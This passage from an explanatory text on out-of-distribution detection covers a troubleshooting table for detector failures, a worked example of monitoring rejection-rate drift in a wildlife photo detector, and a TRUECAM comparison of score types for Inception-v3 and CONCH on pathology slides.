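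| The threshold data overlap with the training data | The detector rejects too many ID inputs from the first day | Split by patient, camera or recording |
| The ID data drift after installation | The share of rejected inputs gradually changes | Check recent inputs and recalibrate |
| A minority of ID inputs score as low as OOD inputs | AUROC is good but FPR95 is poor | Look at the lowest-scoring ID inputs for a common cause |
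| The score has the wrong sign | AUROC is far below 50% on easy OOD data | Check the formula |
| The test contains only far-OOD data | Test results are excellent, but new classes pass in use | Add near-OOD samples from the domain |

Drift is the easiest of these to monitor automatically. With 1% OOD inputs, the wildlife detector should reject 5% of ID photographs and 67% of OOD ones, or 5.6% of the total. Among 1,000 independent photographs, this means about 56 rejections, with a standard deviation of seven. If a batch has 90 rejections, someone has to examine a sample to determine whether OOD inputs have become more common or the ID photographs look different.

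If known animals in unusual weather caused the increase, the developer should check the classifier's accuracy on those photographs before lowering the threshold. Otherwise the detector may start accepting photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Drift can also raise the scores of OOD inputs, which reduces the number of alarms and is harder to notice. The main protection against this is to check accepted inputs regularly.

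Changing the network requires a new comparison of scores as well as a new threshold. With Inception-v3, TRUECAM detected OOD slides better from class probabilities than from an uncertainty score based on distance to the training data. With CONCH, a larger network pretrained on pathology images and text, the uncertainty score did better, with an AUROC of 98.4% compared with 75.0% for the class probabilities.
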